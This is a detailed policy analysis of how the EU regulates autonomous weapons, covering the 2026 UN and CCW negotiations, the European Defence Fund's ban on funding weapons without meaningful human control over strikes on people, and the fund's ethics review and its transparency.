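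The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after late changes. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others weakened provisions that had wide support. The group removed references to design and development, to ethics, and to the weapons' predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The ICRC told the preparatory meeting that the group had also removed the prohibition on unpredictable autonomous weapons. The report kept a definition, the need for control and human judgement, some measures to implement this, and the principle that responsibility cannot be transferred to a machine.

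Protocol I already prohibits EU states from using weapons whose effects they cannot limit, so their legal loss is smaller than it may look. But they lost a chance to agree on what that prohibition means for software whose behaviour developers cannot fully predict, which would have helped engineers and weapons reviewers.

### How EU states differ

EU governments broadly agree that people must control the use of force. They have mainly disagreed about how quickly to seek binding rules and whether to do so without the major military powers.

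Austria and Ireland have been among the states most insistent on moving beyond discussion. At the preparatory meeting, Austria said that another mandate for discussion would solve nothing, and Ireland rejected a simple extension of the group's work. France could accept negotiations but would also settle for a mandate that everyone supported. Germany called the report an excellent result given the differences between states. It looked forward to discussing the next mandate but did not demand a treaty. Italy and Spain also welcomed the report and were less specific about what should follow.

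Belgium worked with both camps. It presented a paper on possible next steps with France, Germany and Singapore, then joined Austria, Ireland and four countries outside Europe in a more ambitious proposal. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes this second plan, under which experts would have negotiated a protocol over 25 days in 2027.

The EU also speaks in Geneva as an observer. In its joint statements, it has long held that humans must make decisions about lethal force, control the weapons they use and remain accountable. For years these statements did not demand a treaty, on which the member states disagreed.

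The votes in the UN General Assembly show a similar pattern. Its resolutions do not bind states, but it decides by majority, so no government can veto them. In December 2023 the Assembly voted 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, to adopt its first resolution on autonomous weapons, which Austria led. No EU state opposed it or abstained. A year later the Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold consultations in New York, but Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania were among the 15 states that abstained. All five border Russia, Belarus or Ukraine, and may feel they have more to lose from limits that Russia would ignore. A third resolution passed in December 2025 by 164 votes to 6. The United States and Russia voted against it, but no EU state did.

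### The Review Conference of November 2026

By September 2026, 76 states supported negotiations on an instrument, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, more than half its membership. The Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November, was their chance to turn the experts' report into a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

The first obstacle was procedural. On the eve of the conference, Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons* that diplomats expected Russia to challenge the custom of letting observer organisations speak. Russia then blocked the agenda on the opening day.

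A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. By Thursday evening, opponents had offered weaker alternatives for all its main terms. The "protocol" became a "framework protocol", then a protocol again, and finally an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both points, and by half past three both had been removed. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal status.

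Løvold, who favours a treaty, considers this a failure that leaves Russia and the United States with a veto over binding rules. In *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, Ziegler (2026) reports that the diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The new task goes slightly further than the old one, since the parties are now to work on an instrument and not only on its elements. But they must still decide by consensus, and Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

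Supporters of a treaty could now negotiate one outside the CCW, as governments did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. At the preparatory meeting, Singapore warned that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building these weapons stayed out. South Africa, which wants negotiations, also advised against moving them elsewhere.

Both sides can cite the mine ban. Most of the world joined it without the United States, Russia or China, but five EU states left once they felt threatened by Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons might come under the same pressure sooner, because armies already regard autonomy as a defence against jamming. Even so, a treaty among willing states would give its members common rules on testing, updates and human control, which the CCW may not produce for years.

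### REAIM and the Council of Europe

The voluntary texts from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) cover decision support, testing and training as well as weapons. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, held between those in The Hague and A Coruña, 61 states endorsed a "Blueprint for Action". The 35 states that signed the 2026 text in A Coruña included France, Germany and the Netherlands, but not the United States or China. That text affirms human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and encourages risk assessments and clear chains of command. It provides for no inspectors or penalties, and each signatory can decide for itself how much testing is enough.

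The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a binding convention on AI in 2024, and the EU signed it that September. Article 3 excludes national defence entirely, in line with the organisation's founding statute, so the convention adds no new duties for an army's targeting software. States also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law, including human rights obligations. The European Convention on Human Rights can still apply to some military operations, including detention abroad, although the European Court of Human Rights has restricted how far it applies during active fighting between states.

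## The ban on EU money for certain autonomous weapons

The EU's binding rules written specifically for autonomous weapons are conditions on funding. The main one is Article 10(6) of the European Defence Fund (EDF) regulation. It excludes projects to develop anything whose use, development or production international law prohibits, such as chemical weapons. It also excludes projects to develop lethal autonomous weapons that do not offer "the possibility for meaningful human control" over the selection of targets and the decision to engage them, but only for "strikes against humans". The fund may still pay for early warning systems and for countermeasures with a defensive purpose.

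The fund's €9.45 billion budget includes €1.5 billion that the Union added in 2024 for strategic technologies. According to The Brussels Times' *EU amends defence funding processes, sets stage for Ukraine's involvement*, the Commission had committed almost €6.5 billion by February 2026. Between 4% and 8% of the budget (roughly €380 million to €760 million) must go to disruptive technologies, the category most likely to include new kinds of autonomous weapon. In 2026 the Commission set aside €1 billion for equipment including semi-autonomous vessels, missile interceptors, battle tanks and rocket launchers (Euronews, 2026).

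The Commission applies the condition when it selects projects. Because the regulation is an ordinary EU law and not a foreign policy decision, a rejected applicant could challenge the Commission's interpretation in the EU courts. A campaign group that thought the Commission too lenient would find it much harder to bring a case. Since December 2025 the regulation has let Ukraine take part in the EDF, and Ukrainian companies that join its projects must meet the same condition.

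### How the wording changed

The Commission's 2018 proposal did not ban funding for these weapons. A recital mentioned weapons designed to "carry out lethal strikes without any human control over the engagement decisions" and made their eligibility depend on developments in international law. No treaty prohibited them, so the Commission could have funded them. Parltrack's *150 Amendments of Constanze KREHL related to 2018/0254(COD)* shows that one member of the European Parliament tried to add that they "should be excluded from Union funding". The exclusion would still have been only in a recital, which is not binding.

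*The European Defence Fund* (Turek, 2024), a paper for the disarmament group Article 36, describes how the Parliament put a ban into the binding part of the law. The Parliament's first version excluded such weapons if people lacked meaningful control over "the critical functions of selecting and attacking individual targets". The Parliament and the Council then agreed on the present wording, and all 27 governments voted for the regulation in 2021.

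As in the Commission's proposal, the final text also makes the eligibility of new defence products subject to developments in international law (recital 10, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2018)476*, 2021). If states agree on a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons, projects to develop them could become ineligible without an amendment to the EDF Regulation.

### What each term covers

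Article 2 of the regulation defines 24 terms, but not "lethal autonomous weapons" or "meaningful human control", so the Commission has to work out their meaning case by case.

Article 10 probably covers early research too, if the aim is to build such a weapon. The regulation funds "research actions" and "development actions" from separate budgets, but Article 10 is one of the rules common to both, and it says "development" rather than using the defined term "development action". Components are harder to classify. For example, software that recognises people in thermal images could be used in a drone that looks for wounded soldiers or in one that attacks them. A consortium that writes this software isn't developing a weapon, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply, although the software could later become the essential part of an ineligible weapon.

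The word "lethal" makes little difference for a weapon that attacks people with explosives, but it could matter for a robot that fires rubber bullets or delivers electric shocks. A company might describe such a robot as non-lethal, although such weapons sometimes kill.

The final text weakens the Parliament's amendment most with the words "the possibility for". The Parliament wanted to exclude weapons that operate without meaningful human control, but the final text only requires that a weapon allow such control. For example, a drone might have one setting in which the operator approves each strike and another in which the software attacks by itself. The Parliament's wording would have put the drone's funding at risk. Under the final wording it is probably eligible, even if an army later leaves it in the second setting for a whole war.

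The word "meaningful" limits how far a developer can exploit this, because a button that nobody could press in time does not make meaningful control possible. The Commission's recital lacked this safeguard. It covered only weapons without "any" human control, so even a token button might have exempted a weapon.

Selection means choosing a target, and engagement means deciding to attack it. The Commission's recital mentioned only engagement. The final text covers both, but it is unclear whether a weapon is eligible if its operator can control only one. For example, the software may choose a person to attack while the operator can only cancel the attack. On a strict reading, this weapon is ineligible because people must be able to control both decisions. On a lenient reading, it is eligible because the exclusion applies only when they can control neither. The strict reading seems better, because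 on the lenient one the Parliament would have weakened the rule by adding selection.

The negotiators also dropped the word "individual" from the Parliament's wording, which would have required someone to have control over the choice of each target. Under the final text, a commander who authorises an attack on the armed men in a particular wood has arguably made the selection decision for all of them.

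The ban covers only strikes against humans, a limit that was also not in the Parliament's first amendment. The fund can therefore support weapons that attack radars or empty vehicles with no possibility of human control. The ban is much narrower than the ICRC's proposed ban on all autonomous weapons that target people.

The exception covers early warning systems and "countermeasures for defensive purposes". Early warning systems detect attacks and don't strike anyone, so they hardly needed an exception. A countermeasure that shoots down missiles is also outside the ban anyway, because it doesn't strike humans. The exception therefore matters only for countermeasures that might strike people, such as an automatic gun that guards a base and fires at intruders. If that gun counts as a defensive countermeasure, the fund could support an autonomous weapon that kills people without any possibility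 of human control. Most armies describe most of their weapons as defensive, so a broad reading of the exception would leave little of the ban. Turek leaves the scope of the exception to a separate analysis.

### Four imagined projects

The clearest case for exclusion from EU funding is a small munition that circles over an area for up to half an hour, dives at anyone its software classifies as an enemy soldier, and cannot be called back by its operator. Its developers could argue that the operator exercises control before launch by choosing the place, the time and the type of target. That argument has some force if the munition flies for thirty seconds over a trench that the operator is watching. But over half an hour, people enter and leave the area, and nobody controls which of them the munition attacks.

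The same munition would probably be eligible if it had an abort function that sent the operator a picture of the person it had selected and waited five seconds for the operator to cancel, provided that five seconds were enough to understand the picture. But if one operator supervises twenty munitions and six of them send pictures at once, the operator has less than a second for each.

If the munition attacks whenever it loses its radio link, its operator can control it on a test range but perhaps not at the front, where the enemy may jam the link. It is unclear whether the possibility of control still counts if the enemy can remove it. The developers could avoid the problem by making the munition break off its attack when the link fails, but it would then be useless against an enemy who jams it.

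A third project, a swarm of drones that finds and attacks military vehicles without any link to an operator, is probably eligible for the fund's money, even though it would kill people. Its eligibility depends on what "strikes against humans" means. If the phrase refers to what a weapon is designed to detect and attack, the fund can pay for the swarm. If it also covers a strike on a truck and its driver, the swarm is ineligible. But that reading would extend the ban to most autonomous weapons that attack ships, aircraft and tanks, and lawmakers would have had little reason to limit it to strikes against humans. The swarm would still have to comply with international humanitarian law, for example by telling an army truck from an ambulance.

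The fourth, an automatic gun that shoots down small drones, is the easiest to approve because it attacks objects and is a defensive countermeasure. The fund can support it even if it fires without human approval. If its developers extended it to helicopters, which have crews, the same question would arise as with the vehicles, but the exception for defensive countermeasures would probably still make it eligible.

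Eligibility is only a minimum. Any of these projects could still fail the fund's ethics review or lose to a better proposal.

### After the 2026 reform

The Union has amended much of the EDF Regulation since 2021, but not this ban. In June 2026 negotiators from the Parliament and the Council agreed on a "defence omnibus", which changes several laws to speed up defence projects. Their compromise text amends or deletes thirteen articles of the EDF Regulation but leaves Article 10 unchanged. Both institutions approved the agreement in the autumn, and the regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 3 November, according to Europalov's *Forsvarsberedskap og tilrettelegging av forsvarsinvesteringer knyttet til farlige stoffer (Omnibus V)* (2026).

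Two of the changes affect weapons that the fund may support. The fund can now pay for tests in Ukraine, which the recitals recommend partly because operational conditions there are realistic. Such tests could show whether operators keep control of a weapon when the enemy is jamming it. Previously, the Commission had to be told of any transfer of ownership of a project's results to a country outside the fund. The compromise text limits this duty, one of the few that continue after a development project ends, to transfers within three years of the final payment.

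### Other EU defence programmes

Article 10(6) applies only to the EDF. The Union's other defence programmes have their own eligibility rules, so a similar ban would have to be written into each one. Two of them have ended: ASAP, adopted in July 2023 to increase the production of ammunition and missiles, and EDIRPA, adopted that October to encourage governments to buy weapons together. EDIP has €1.5 billion for 2026 and 2027, including for joint procurement. SAFE is far larger than any of these and offers governments up to €150 billion in loans for defence purchases, which can include drones and AI.

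These four programmes mainly support the production or purchase of weapons that have already been developed. The EDF's wording excludes only projects for "development", so using it here would not stop a government from borrowing money to buy a finished autonomous munition. To be effective, a ban in these programmes would have to cover production and purchase.

The same problem arises in AGILE, a €115 million programme for 2027 that offers small companies fast grants for new defence products. The Council of the EU's *Letter to the Chairs of the European Parliament's SEDE and ITRE Committees* (2026) contains the compromise text, which repeats the EDF's ban and its exception word for word. The numbering suggests that negotiators added the ban to the Commission's draft. AGILE also supports demonstrations and market uptake, but the ban mentions only development. The next exclusion is broader,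 covering "actions related to cluster munitions". AGILE might therefore be able to help an army try out a finished autonomous munition, but not a cluster munition.

AGILE's speed may also weaken the check. Under a recital, the Commission should ensure that the ban does not unduly burden applicants, and evaluating it should not delay the programme. The Commission may award a grant based on an applicant's own declaration that it is eligible. It is then supposed to complete a full evaluation within four months of the application deadline, and it cannot pay until it has. A false declaration should therefore not lead to a payment, but officials will have little time to apply a test as vague as meaningful human control. BILL's *Programme for agile and rapid defence innovation (AGILE)* (2026), an automated legislative tracker, listed the programme as adopted in early November.

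The EDF ends in 2027. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would combine the activities of 14 programmes in a European Competitiveness Fund and repeal the EDF Regulation, including Article 10(6). Future defence grants would then be subject to a ban only if the new law contained one. Governments were still discussing the proposal in April 2026, when the Council's presidency sent them the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

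### The narrower definition of "controversial weapons"

The EU has kept its conditions on grants but relaxed a related rule for private investors. Some EU climate benchmarks, which investment funds use to guide what they buy, must exclude companies involved in "controversial weapons". Sédou (2026), in *L'Omnibus défense de la Commission européenne*, explains that the old definition of this term referred to international treaties, United Nations principles and, where relevant, national law. It was broad, and its interpretation could vary between countries.

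The new definition covers only weapons expressly banned by an international arms convention that a majority of member states have joined. That leaves anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions, biological weapons and chemical weapons. The definition excludes nuclear weapons because only three member states have signed the treaty that prohibits them.

No convention bans autonomous weapons, so they are not on the list either. A fund that follows these rules could hold shares in a company that builds the munition without an abort function, even though the EDF could not fund the munition's development. Under the old definition, a cautious fund manager might have counted such a weapon as controversial, though nothing clearly required this. Sédou, who works for a network that campaigns against the arms trade, argues that AI could give weapons features that conflict with humanitarian law, and that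 banks will still be able to include such weapons in sustainable portfolios.

Sédou also warns that the list could shrink as countries leave treaties. That is possible but not imminent. Even after the five recent departures, 22 member states still belong to the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and nine more would have to leave before only a minority of member states belonged to it.

### How useful a precedent the ban is

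Turek calls the EDF Regulation the first binding international act to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons. Several EU governments had objected to the term "meaningful human control" in international talks but accepted it as a legal test in the regulation. Some had also argued that special rules on autonomous weapons that target people were unnecessary or unworkable. Turek argues that the regulation undermines both positions, and that it combines a ban with requirements for everything else, much like the two-tier approach in the UN talks.

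The unanimous vote is limited evidence that governments supported the ban, because they voted on the whole regulation. A government that disliked the ban would have had to oppose a fund worth nearly €8 billion at the time. Accepting a condition on EU grants also restricts a government much less than signing a treaty that binds its army, because it can still develop the same weapon with its own money.

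Turek also infers from the separate ban that lawmakers considered existing international law insufficient. This is plausible, since the general exclusion of prohibited weapons would otherwise have been enough. But the lawmakers may only have wanted to avoid an argument about what the law already prohibits.

The regulation is probably more useful as a source of practical experience. Turek proposes inviting EDF officials to international discussions to explain how they apply the test of meaningful human control. Even a few anonymised decisions would help, for instance on how many seconds an operator needs or what a weapon should do when it loses its communications link. Turek does not treat the regulation's wording as the final goal, because it leaves out autonomous weapons that target people but allow human control.

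The ban's most important limit is that it applies only to EU funding and does not stop member states from building these weapons with their own money. The EDF's budget averages about €1.35 billion a year over seven years, while EU governments spent roughly €13 billion on defence research and development in 2024.

The exclusion applies to the whole of an EDF project, though, including the part the EU does not fund. The fund normally pays at most 20% of the cost of a prototype, and governments or companies pay the rest, so a €50 million prototype can be subject to the exclusion because of a €10 million EU contribution. At least two participating countries must also intend to buy the product or use the technology, so armies are more likely to adopt the design. But the Union does not own the result, and member states decide on exports. Once the project is over, an army could pay the manufacturer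 to remove the abort function, and Article 10(6) would not prevent it.

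## How the European Defence Fund reviews the ethics of projects

The fund's ethics review, unlike the ban in Article 10(6), applies to every kind of project, including decision-support software and medical research. Article 7 of the EDF Regulation sets out the procedure. Projects must comply with EU, national and international law, including the Charter of Fundamental Rights, and with ethical principles "also reflected" in that law. This wording ties ethics closely to law, so an expert who considered a lawful weapon immoral would have little basis for rejecting it.

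### From the self-assessment to the grant

The applicants make the first assessment themselves. An average EDF project has 19 participants from eight countries, according to the European Commission's June 2025 report on the fund. Together they fill in a questionnaire about ethical issues. If they answer yes to a question, they describe the problem and how they intend to deal with it.

Commission officials and independent experts then screen the proposal for serious ethical issues before anyone signs a grant agreement. The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the European Defence Fund* (2025) lists three possible outcomes: clearance, conditional clearance, and no clearance. A proposal that gets no clearance goes on to an ethics assessment, which also involves independent experts.

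Article 7 requires these experts to have varied backgrounds, in particular in defence ethics, and to come from as many member states as possible. They also need a security clearance from their own government, which narrows the choice. Project officers complained that this requirement kept out former defence staff who now work freelance, and the Commission reported a lack of experts from smaller countries. The clearance requirement probably keeps out academic ethicists and human rights lawyers in even greater numbers, because they seldom need a clearance for their other work.

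The Commission writes any conditions it sets into the grant agreement. For example, it can require the consortium to appoint an independent ethics adviser. The self-assessment also becomes part of the agreement. If the consortium wrote in it that an operator will confirm every target, that promise can become a contractual duty, and the Commission can check compliance through reviews and audits. Under the EU's standard grant terms, the Commission can reduce or end a grant after a serious breach.

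Participants must separately obtain any approvals they need from national or local ethics committees and from bodies such as data protection authorities before the relevant activity starts. They can receive the grant before they have these approvals, and they have to show them to the Commission only on request. The approvals matter most for experiments on people, such as tests of exoskeletons or mind-controlled machinery. These ethics committees protect the people taking part, such as a pilot trying out a new cockpit, but they normally have no mandate to consider the people the aircraft might attack.

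The Commission must reject proposals that are not "ethically acceptable". The regulation does not define the phrase, so decisions depend largely on the experts' judgement and on what applicants are required to tell them.

### The questions about AI

Applicants use the European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021), a guide for several EU funding programmes. The current version, 2.0, dates from July 2021, when the Commission added rules for the EDF. *Ethics Appraisal Procedure* (2026), a set of slides on the EU's civilian research programme Horizon Europe, still cited that version in March 2026. The guide describes the AI Act as a pending proposal and encourages applicants to use a voluntary checklist, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, until the Act is in force. The final Act excluded military systems, so nothing has replaced the checklist for most EDF projects.

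EDF applicants must answer these questions about AI:

| Question | What the proposal must explain | Supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| Does the project develop, deploy or use AI? | How users will learn what the system can and cannot do and how it reaches decisions; measures against bias; respect for fundamental rights; ethical risks and how to reduce them | Where relevant, a risk assessment and a plan to reduce the risks, covering development, deployment and the time after it; copies of ethics approvals |
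| Could the AI stigmatise or discriminate against people? | Measures against bias, discrimination and stigma | None specified |
| Does the AI interact with, replace or influence human decisions, for example on life or health? | How humans will keep meaningful control over the most important parts of the decision; how affected people will know that AI is involved | Where relevant, information sheets and consent forms |
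| If the AI is in a weapon system, is it possible to establish which functions are automated or autonomous? | Why the project needs them; how humans will keep meaningful control | A detailed overview of the automated functions |
| Could the AI functions make the weapon indiscriminate? | The same two points | A description of the automated navigation and of the weapon's ability to tell targets apart |
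| Could the weapon have an autonomous mode for self-protection, and if so, can it reliably distinguish threats from everything else? | The same two points | An explanation of how an "ethics algorithmic assessment" will work |
| Does the AI raise any other ethical issue, such as covert or deceptive AI? | How the consortium will deal with it | A risk assessment and a plan to reduce the risks |

These questions cover much more than the ban in Article 10(6). The third question applies to software that recommends targets, which the ban does not cover. The questions about weapons apply even if the weapon only strikes objects, and applicants answering them must justify autonomy that the ban would allow.

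However, much of the surrounding advice comes from civilian AI ethics and fits weapons badly. The Commission warns that an AI system may be "inherently problematic" if it risks causing people physical harm, which is true of nearly every weapon. Applicants must explain how affected people will know that AI is involved, but an army will not tell enemy soldiers that software has selected them as targets. The experts therefore have to decide for themselves which civilian principles still apply. The Commission also accepts several forms of human oversight, including a person on the loop, so an applicant doesn't have to promise that a person will approve each attack.

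One AI question in the guide applies only to Horizon Europe applicants, who must consider whether their AI could harm society through "plausible alternative uses" and, in serious cases, assess its effect on human rights. A general section on the misuse of results applies to all programmes, including the EDF, but the AI questions do not require EDF applicants to consider, for instance, whether a government could use their surveillance drone against its own citizens.

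### What a good answer would have to show

The Commission prescribes no error rates or response times. A consortium might, for example, want to build an armoured vehicle that can shoot down incoming rockets by itself and has software that recommends targets to the gunner. "A human will remain on the loop at all times" would be a poor answer because it does not specify what that human can do.

A convincing answer would list detection, tracking, ranking, aiming and firing separately, and specify who can start and stop each one in each mode. It would also describe what the gunner's screen shows, how many seconds the gunner has to decide, what the gunner can check besides the software's recommendation, and what happens if the gunner does nothing.

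The case for automation should be equally specific. A rocket fired from 500 metres away at 250 metres per second arrives in two seconds. That is a good reason to automate the defence against the rocket, but not to let the software attack the people who fired it.

To show that the vehicle can tell targets apart, the consortium should report the software's errors for each kind of object, because overall accuracy can be high even when the software makes serious errors. Suppose the software classifies 10,000 objects in a test, 50 of them ambulances. It could mistake every ambulance for a military truck and still be 99.5% accurate if it got everything else right.

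At the proposal stage, though, the vehicle does not exist yet. If applicants cannot yet identify the risks, the Commission lets them describe how they will look for them or explain why they don't need to. Often the best they can offer is a test plan with limits beyond which they would change the design or stop. The reviewers then judge that plan, and whether the consortium follows it depends on checks during the project.

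### What is known of the results

Article 7 required the European Commission to cover the ethics procedures in its interim evaluation of the fund. The Commission did so in June 2025, in a single box of text. It reported that 142 proposals from the 2021 to 2023 calls had entered ethics screening and that it had carried out six ethics assessments. It did not report how many proposals received conditional clearance or how many it rejected on ethical grounds, so the published figures do not show whether the review has ever stopped a project.

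Even the figure of 142 is hard to interpret. The Commission's other figures imply that it received roughly 500 proposals in those three years, so it seems to have screened only a minority, probably those in line for funding. But by early 2025 the fund had 162 projects under way, more than the number screened. The Commission does not explain the difference, though some projects may have received money without a call for proposals.

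Six assessments could mean that applicants know the rules and design their projects to comply, that the screening is lenient, or that conditions imposed at screening resolve most problems. Without the number of conditional clearances, nobody outside the process can tell which.

In June 2023, Özlem Demirel, a left-wing member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission whether it had ever found a project ethically unacceptable and modified, suspended or rejected it, and if so, how often. The Commission took almost ten months to answer. Its reply, which Pere Brunet reprints in *The European Defence Fund: The Opaque Use of Public Funds* (2024), was that it had rejected none of the proposals that received conditional clearance after an ethics assessment, because the applicants had all met the requirements while preparing the grant agreement. That suggests the conditions had some effect.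 But the Commission gave no numbers and did not say whether any proposal had failed to get even conditional clearance.

One project is publicly known to have gone through an ethics assessment. EPIIC, which received €75 million, develops cockpit systems that help fighter pilots work with uncrewed aircraft. Its grant agreement contains ethical recommendations and conditions. The Commission says it monitors how the consortium carries them out, particularly for AI, but it has not said what the conditions are.

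### A study of six projects

Brunet wrote the study for the Centre Delàs, a peace research institute in Barcelona, with the European Network Against Arms Trade (ENAAT). It examines six of the 60 projects from the 2021 calls. Each of the six received more than €40 million, and together they received 34% of the money awarded. The researchers chose them for their size and to cover a range of technologies, so they do not represent the smaller projects.

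Much of the evidence consists of written questions that Demirel and Marc Botenga, another member of the Parliament, sent the Commission in December 2023, and the answers they received in April 2024. Brunet concludes that four of the six projects involve AI: a patrol ship, a family of armoured vehicles, EPIIC, and EICACS, which develops standards so that different countries' combat aircraft and drones can work together. The other two develop medical treatments and high-altitude surveillance platforms.

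The Commission's answers on AI give little detail. For EPIIC, the members of the Parliament asked which tasks the aircraft would perform automatically and which the pilot would control. The Commission replied that pilots would always supervise the aircraft under their responsibility, but did not list the tasks. For EICACS, Botenga asked for at least five technical requirements for on-board AI. The Commission named none, and said the project would produce guidance on how to develop and validate AI functions, including safety-critical ones. For the ship and the armoured vehicles, it said the projects would consider "trustworthy" AI for uses such as managing damage and assessing threats.

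Some of this vagueness is reasonable. EICACS was still working out its requirements, and a full list of a fighter's automated functions could help an enemy. But the Commission could have said whether a pilot must confirm each attack by an accompanying drone, since this would not reveal how the drone works.

Brunet calls the self-assessments "basically a box-ticking exercise" and wants independent civilian experts to examine all AI systems in EDF projects. The study shows convincingly that outsiders cannot check the review, but it examines no completed self-assessments and so does not show that the review is superficial. The questionnaire requires explanations and documents as well as ticks, but the public cannot see whether applicants' answers are any good.

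### The request for documents

In May 2024, ENAAT also requested all documents on how the Commission had reviewed the legal and ethical compliance of the 101 projects funded from the 2021 and 2022 calls. The correspondence is public in ENAAT's *Ethics screening and assessments under the European Defence Fund*.

The Commission's defence industry department treated this as a request for four documents. One, the guide for applicants, was already public. The department refused to release the other three, which were the fund's evaluation methodology and two guidance notes, from 2021 and 2023, on international humanitarian law. It said disclosure would seriously undermine its decision-making.

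ENAAT appealed the next day, arguing that the public had an overriding interest in knowing whether the EU was developing new weapons lawfully. On 1 August the Commission's Secretariat-General, which handles such appeals, overruled the department and released all three documents. According to Brunet, they contain very little beyond lists of treaties and references.

ENAAT had asked about 101 projects, but none of the four documents concerned a particular project. Its appeal sought only the three withheld documents and did not challenge the department's narrow reading of the request, so the Commission never had to decide whether it could release an individual screening report with the sensitive parts blacked out. A new request for one such report, perhaps EPIIC's, would test this better.

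### The inquiry into the experts

Ethics reviews under Article 7 rely on independent experts. In November 2023, the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, opened an inquiry into how independent these experts are. The Ombudsman questioned the Commission and inspected 15 confidential documents.

Some of the safeguards were already strict. At least three experts, each of a different nationality, evaluate each proposal, and none comes from the project coordinator's country. Experts declare that they have no conflict of interest, first in a survey and then for each proposal. Of the about 300 people who had expressed interest in the work, 52 reported an actual or possible conflict.

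The European Ombudsman's December 2024 *Decision on how the European Commission ensures that there are no conflicts* found that the Commission relied largely on what the experts told it. The Commission compared their CVs with the list of applicants but did not systematically ask about shares or family ties, so it could have missed an expert whose spouse worked for an applicant.

The Ombudsman's staff also read nine internal notes on conflicts of interest that experts had declared after receiving the proposals. Only two notes recorded a full assessment under the code of conduct, but in all nine cases the Commission had removed the expert from at least the proposal concerned. The European Ombudsman's *Report on the inspection of documents* describes three other cases in which officials identified a conflict from who the expert's employer was and excluded the expert. The Commission had the power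 to audit experts after their work but had never used it.

The European Ombudsman suggested a signed declaration of interests and a standard template for assessing conflicts. In *Information from the Commission regarding the suggestions for improvement*, the European Commission agreed to ask experts about family connections with the defence industry and direct investments in defence companies. Its evaluation software would compare the answers with the list of applicants and would later also search public sources. The Commission also agreed to keep structured records of its assessments, according to the Ombudsman's *Commission improves conflict of interest measures for experts evaluating European Defence Fund* (2025).

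These changes close the most obvious gap, but until the software can search public sources reliably, it can only find interests that experts declare. Experts also do not have to state how much they have invested, so officials cannot tell a small investment from a large one without asking. The inquiry covered all the fund's outside experts, most of whom assess technology or costs, and it did not examine the quality of the ethics reviews.

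### Why the Commission keeps the reviews secret

The EU normally publishes the names of experts who evaluate grant proposals, but the EDF Regulation makes an exception. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that secrecy shields the experts from pressure and protects their independence, and that publishing details of their defence expertise could undermine their security credentials. Proposals also contain commercially sensitive information, and the Commission classifies its evaluation reports until it has informed the applicants of the result.

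There are good reasons to withhold technical details and the names of reviewers. A company with tens of millions of euros at stake has a motive to lobby a reviewer, and a foreign intelligence service might be interested in one too. But secrecy prevents journalists and campaigners from discovering conflicts of interest that the Commission has missed, so the internal checks have to be better than in programmes that publish reviewers' names.

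The same reasons do not justify withholding statistics, because the number of rejections would not identify experts or reveal designs. The Commission could also publish anonymised summaries of typical conditions, which would help future applicants. Article 7 requires it to make the ethics procedures "as transparent as possible", and it could make them much more transparent without endangering anyone.

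### What the 2026 omnibus changed

The defence omnibus did not amend Article 7. The self-assessment, the screening and the duty to reject unacceptable proposals all remain.

Under the compromise text, which amends a European Commission proposal, every project proposal must still show excellence in defence and good implementation. The Commission now also chooses at least one further criterion for each call from a list that includes innovation and cross-border cooperation. Ethics is not on the list, so although a consortium must pass the ethics review, it gains no points for designing a system that is easier to control than the rules require.

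Small companies will get much shorter and simpler application and evaluation procedures. They will still have to complete the self-assessment, but reviewers may have less time to study it. The text also clarifies when the Commission may exceptionally award a grant without a call for proposals. Projects funded this way still need an ethics screening because Article 7 does not exempt them.

The new text also drops the requirement that the Commission select projects itself, so another body could do so in future. The Commission has already entrusted the management of 29 projects to the European Defence Agency and to OCCAR, an organisation through which several governments manage joint arms programmes. Article 7 still makes the Commission responsible for the ethics screening, so the Commission and the selecting body would have to share files early enough for the screening result to be taken into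 account.

The fund's support for tests in Ukraine applies retroactively from January 2025. A project could therefore pass its ethics review with plans to test in Sweden and later add trials in wartime Ukraine. Applicants must tell the Commission if unexpected ethical issues arise, but neither Article 7 nor the omnibus expressly requires a new screening when the test location changes.

### After the grant

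The review covers only research and development. The applicants' risk assessment is supposed to cover deployment too, but the army that deploys the system did not write the assessment and has not promised to follow it. For example, a consortium may assume that each trained operator will supervise one drone, but an army short of soldiers may assign ten drones to each operator.

Armed forces can start using the results of EU-funded defence research quickly. No EDF project had finished by June 2025, but the European Commission reported that Ukrainian forces were already using results from the fund's predecessor programme. These include surveillance and threat recognition software from the AI4DEF project and a ground robot from the iMUGS project that clears mines, carries supplies and evacuates the wounded. A robot like this can also carry a machine gun, and an army that added one with its own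 money would not need a new EU ethics review.

During a project, the Commission can check whether a consortium is keeping its promises. After the project ends, engineers may update the software by retraining it on new data, and Article 7 does not require another ethics review. The national weapons review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I should then cover the update.

When Demirel asked what specific steps the Commission takes to ensure that EDF projects comply with Article 36, it replied that it ensures compliance but named no steps. The duty belongs to states, so neither the Commission nor a consortium can carry it out for them. The Commission could help by sending its ethics files to the governments that plan to buy the product, but Article 7 does not require this. The omnibus obliges companies to negotiate access to a project's results with governments that help fund the project.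 This obligation is meant to support defence planning, but weapons reviewers might be able to obtain test data the same way.

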